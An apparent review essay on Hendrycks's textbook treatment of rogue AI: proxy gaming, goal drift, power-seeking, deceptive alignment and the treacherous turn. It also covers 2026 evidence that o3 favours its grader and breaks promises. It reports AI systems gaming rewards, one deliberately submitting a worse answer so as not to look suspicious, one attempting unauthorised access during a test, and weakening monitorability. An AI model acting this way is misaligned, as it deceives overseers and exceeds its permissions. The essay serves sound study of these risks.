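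The pages on national regulation have dated as well. Hendrycks discusses how governments might regulate AI, with examples from food, medicines, cars and aircraft, but he doesn't mention the EU's AI Act. The Act came into force in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. A student who relies on the chapter won't learn how one of the largest markets already regulates AI.

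Hendrycks cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI experts, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, compared with 2059 in a similar survey a year earlier. He warns against ruling out human-level AI in the "coming years", yet his chapter summary says that AI could surpass people across a broad range of tasks in "coming decades". That already looked slow before the book reached print, since Häggström wrote in June 2024 that many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years. Hendrycks also treats AI that speeds up its own development as hypothetical, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research.

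Hendrycks also predicts that, on current trends, it will be decades before anyone can train a system like GPT-4 on a basic graphics chip. This forecast has held up better than it might seem, because although people can already run models with similar test scores on a single consumer graphics card, developers still train them in data centres. Controlling chips can therefore still limit who builds such models, but does much less to limit who uses them once they are free to download.

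The frameworks have lasted better than the examples. The conflict between measures of fairness is mathematical, so new models won't change it. The four questions about international agreements don't depend on any particular system. Chips are still easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical, regulators can count them, and a few companies dominate their production. The warning about false explanations has become more useful since 2024, because many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may accept that reasoning without question.

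## The treatment of rogue AI

Hendrycks treats rogue AI as the least certain of the four risks in the book. In section 1.5, the extract that BlueDot Impact assigned, he says the mechanisms behind it are "more speculative" than the threats he has covered so far. He discusses the subject at greater length and more carefully in chapter 3.

Hendrycks starts with two Microsoft chatbots. Tay, which the company put on Twitter in 2016, began writing hateful tweets within a day because it learned from users' messages. In 2023, Bing's chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail and ruin him. Both are weak examples of rogue AI. They show that Microsoft had poor control over its products, but Tay was repeating its users' language, and nothing suggests that either chatbot had a goal of its own.

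### Four mechanisms

Hendrycks's argument begins with proxy gaming. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play CoastRunners, a boat race that also awards points for hitting targets. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It kept crashing and set its boat on fire, but it scored more than it could have by following the course. Hendrycks thinks people will always have to give AI systems approximate goals, such as the game's score, because nobody can write down everything they value. He expects more capable systems to find more loopholes in these goals.

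Hendrycks says that an AI system that starts with a good goal might not keep it. He calls this goal drift and describes it as the most speculative part of the section. People first want money for what it buys, but some come to want it for its own sake. He suggests that an AI trained by reward could likewise come to value conditions that often accompany success. His examples of goal drift, which include Nazi Germany and the Red Scare in the United States, all involve people, not AI systems. He also assumes that AI systems will continue to adapt after training.

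The next mechanism is power-seeking, which matters because a bad goal is more dangerous if people can't always stop the system. Hendrycks borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. His evidence from real AI is a game of hide and seek in which the hiders learned to build shelters from movable objects, although OpenAI rewarded them only for staying out of sight. This shows that training can produce useful intermediate steps that nobody asked for, but building shelters in a game is very different from seeking power over people.

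He sums up the case in three premises, which he calls plausible but not certain:

1. People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still look good enough to use.
3. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

He concludes that AI could disempower humanity if all three are true. The first two are easy to accept, but most of the dispute is about the third, which neither of the others implies.

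The last part of the argument concerns deception, which could defeat monitoring. Researchers once trained a robotic claw to grasp a ball and judged it through a single camera. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Hendrycks worries about more deliberate deception, in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop. He illustrates this "treacherous turn" with a story about a company that retrains its AI until it passes every safety test. People come to depend on the AI, and by the time it turns against them, switching it off would be extremely disruptive.

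Hendrycks skips the hardest step in the story, which is explaining why training would produce a goal of self-preservation instead of the helpfulness the company was rewarding. He says only that the AI had developed this goal and that the extra training failed to remove it.

### What chapter 3 adds

Chapter 3 fills some of this gap. Hendrycks explains that training selects systems that perform well, and that many goals could produce good performance in the same training environment. Designers may therefore not know which goal they have produced.

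He also separates problems researchers have already seen, such as proxy gaming, from "tail risks", which are unlikely but would be extremely harmful. The chapter has four sections on tail risks: goals that emerge in training, AI systems that fool their AI supervisors, deceptive alignment, and power-seeking. The separation isn't complete. Most of the discussion of power comes outside the tail-risk sections, even though Hendrycks illustrates it mainly with games, human institutions and thought experiments.

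Hendrycks uses the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that earns good evaluations in order to pursue a secret goal later. He distinguishes this from a system that cheats on evaluations only to get a high score. To be deceptively aligned, a system would need a goal that conflicts with human interests, an understanding that people are evaluating it, and a reason to wait. A system with only short-term goals would gain little from waiting. Testers could try to make a system believe that nobody is watching, but a sophisticated one might recognise the trick. Hendrycks therefore recommends research into what happens inside models, though the book's few pages on that research offer no method that could establish whether a model is deceptively aligned.

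He is more sceptical about power-seeking here than in chapter 1. He writes that if power means the ability to achieve many goals, it is almost true by definition that power is useful, but that this doesn't show it is worth seeking. For example, a driver who wants to avoid traffic could become president and get a motorcade, but would do better to avoid rush hour. Seeking power also takes time and invites retaliation.

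To work out when it would be worthwhile, Hendrycks turns to structural realism, a theory in which states compete for power because no higher authority protects them. He thinks AI systems could face similar pressure under five conditions:

- They aim to preserve themselves.
- No higher authority protects them.
- Others can harm them.
- They pursue long-term goals rationally.
- They can't be sure of one another's intentions.

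He admits that these conditions may not always hold. The list is still useful because it suggests precautions, such as research that would let AI systems verify each other's intentions. Someone who reads only section 1.5 will see the case for expecting power-seeking but miss most of these doubts.

Hendrycks also offers a way to measure power, as the total impact a system is likely to have over time:

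Power(π, s) = E[Σ γ^t × |I(s_t)|]

Here π is the system's behaviour, s is its starting situation and I(s_t) is its impact at time t. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, gives later impact less weight, and E is the average over the futures that the behaviour could lead to. Good and bad impact count equally.

The measure fits badly with Hendrycks's own worry about treacherous turns. If a system has an impact of 1 unit a year for ten years and then 1,000 units in the eleventh, its power is about 355 with γ at 0.9, compared with 7 for a system that never turns. With γ at 0.5, the figures are 3 and 2, so the dangerous system looks almost harmless. Calculating either figure for the dangerous system also requires already knowing that it will turn.

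### A review of the 2022 course

The most detailed known criticism of how Hendrycks teaches this material is about his 2022 course, not the book. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a LessWrong member called zeshen, an oil and gas engineer with no work experience in machine learning, reviewed the course section by section. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, replied.

As an engineer, zeshen found the safety engineering approach "especially valuable" and praised the Swiss cheese model in particular. But to zeshen, the course did not seem to directly address the "hard problem", roughly the worry that a superintelligent AI would exploit even a slight misalignment, so merely reducing misalignment might not prevent catastrophe. Zeshen still thought the course was right to concentrate on practical measures that could gain time. Woodside replied that the course's creators rejected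 the "hard problem" framing because there are many hard problems and people need to work on them iteratively.

That reply is convincing for failures people can see, such as a boat going in circles, because designers can change the reward and try again. It is less convincing for deceptive alignment, because designers see nothing to correct in a system that passes every test. Hendrycks accepts in chapter 3 that behavioural tests alone can't deal with such a system.

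zeshen's review also questioned the course's breadth, saying it was unclear how better defence against cyberattacks would help align AI with human values. Woodside pointed to a discussion of information security and added that thieves could steal a responsible developer's model and use it irresponsibly. The book makes the relevance of cyberdefence clearer because it treats malicious use as a separate risk and doesn't present every topic as a contribution to alignment.

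Several of zeshen's other criticisms still matter because Hendrycks carried much of the material into the book.

| Criticism of the 2022 course | How the book deals with it |
|---|---|
| It lacks concrete accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe | Mostly answered by section 1.5, apart from the missing step in the story |
| The link between deceptive alignment and Trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) is unclear | Answered: finding behaviour that people have tried to hide is practice for finding behaviour that an AI hides |
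| The difference between robustness and alignment is unclear | Partly answered, but proxy gaming comes under robustness and a deceptive form of it under alignment |
| Vulnerability does not fit with robustness in the risk equation | Not answered, since Hendrycks kept the pairing |

One commenter agreed that the course needed more concrete examples of how AI could fail. Another suggested that its creators had deliberately left out the fuller arguments because some students cared only about the technical content and might be put off by talk of existential risk. In reply, zeshen said that if so, it might be better to drop the chapter on existential risk than to quote famous people without engaging with the arguments. Hendrycks instead opened the textbook with the dangers of AI.

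### The charge of speculation

Other critics think such scenarios already get too much attention. Roytburg and Miller describe the argument that AI safety is a distraction. That argument is about the whole field rather than this book, but its criticism of speculation applies better to rogue AI than to the book's other three risks.

Hendrycks can be partly defended because he tells readers which sections are speculative and which dangers are tail risks. Safety engineers also prepare for accidents that have never happened. But they try to estimate how likely those accidents are, while Hendrycks gives no probability for any of the four tail risks in chapter 3, even though probability is a factor in his risk equation.

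Both objections arise because his story doesn't fully explain why training would give an AI a long-term goal of its own. A fuller explanation would add the depth that zeshen wanted and give sceptics a specific claim to test.

### Evidence from 2026

Researchers now have much better evidence about proxy gaming than the boat race example. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training teaches a model to please its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which did not include safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones, and another would learn the reverse. If the model's style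 changes to match the grader's supposed preference, it is following the grader.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earliest one did. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders.

The researchers also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. When the documents said the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had already broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw the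 documents, so they didn't make it less honest.

This strongly supports Hendrycks's view that AI systems can learn to pursue the measure instead of the goal. The boat-racing AI only found a way to score points, whereas o3's behaviour depended on what it had learned about its grader. But the tests were mostly about coding, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish gaming an evaluation, where a model seeks reward for its own sake, from deceptive alignment, where it seeks reward to protect some other goal. Their results therefore don't show that o3 had a secret goal.

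Newer evidence also indicates that models take account of the people checking them. In one example the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way the users preferred. They also cite a case from Anthropic in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Anthropic case is much closer to the deception Hendrycks feared than a claw in front of a camera. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

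The evidence on power-seeking is weaker. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Hendrycks lists obtaining unauthorised access as an example of power-seeking, so the attempt counts by his definition. But the model appears to have been trying to pass the test. His third premise would have stronger support if a system tried to gain lasting control over people, or sought access for a goal unrelated to its task.
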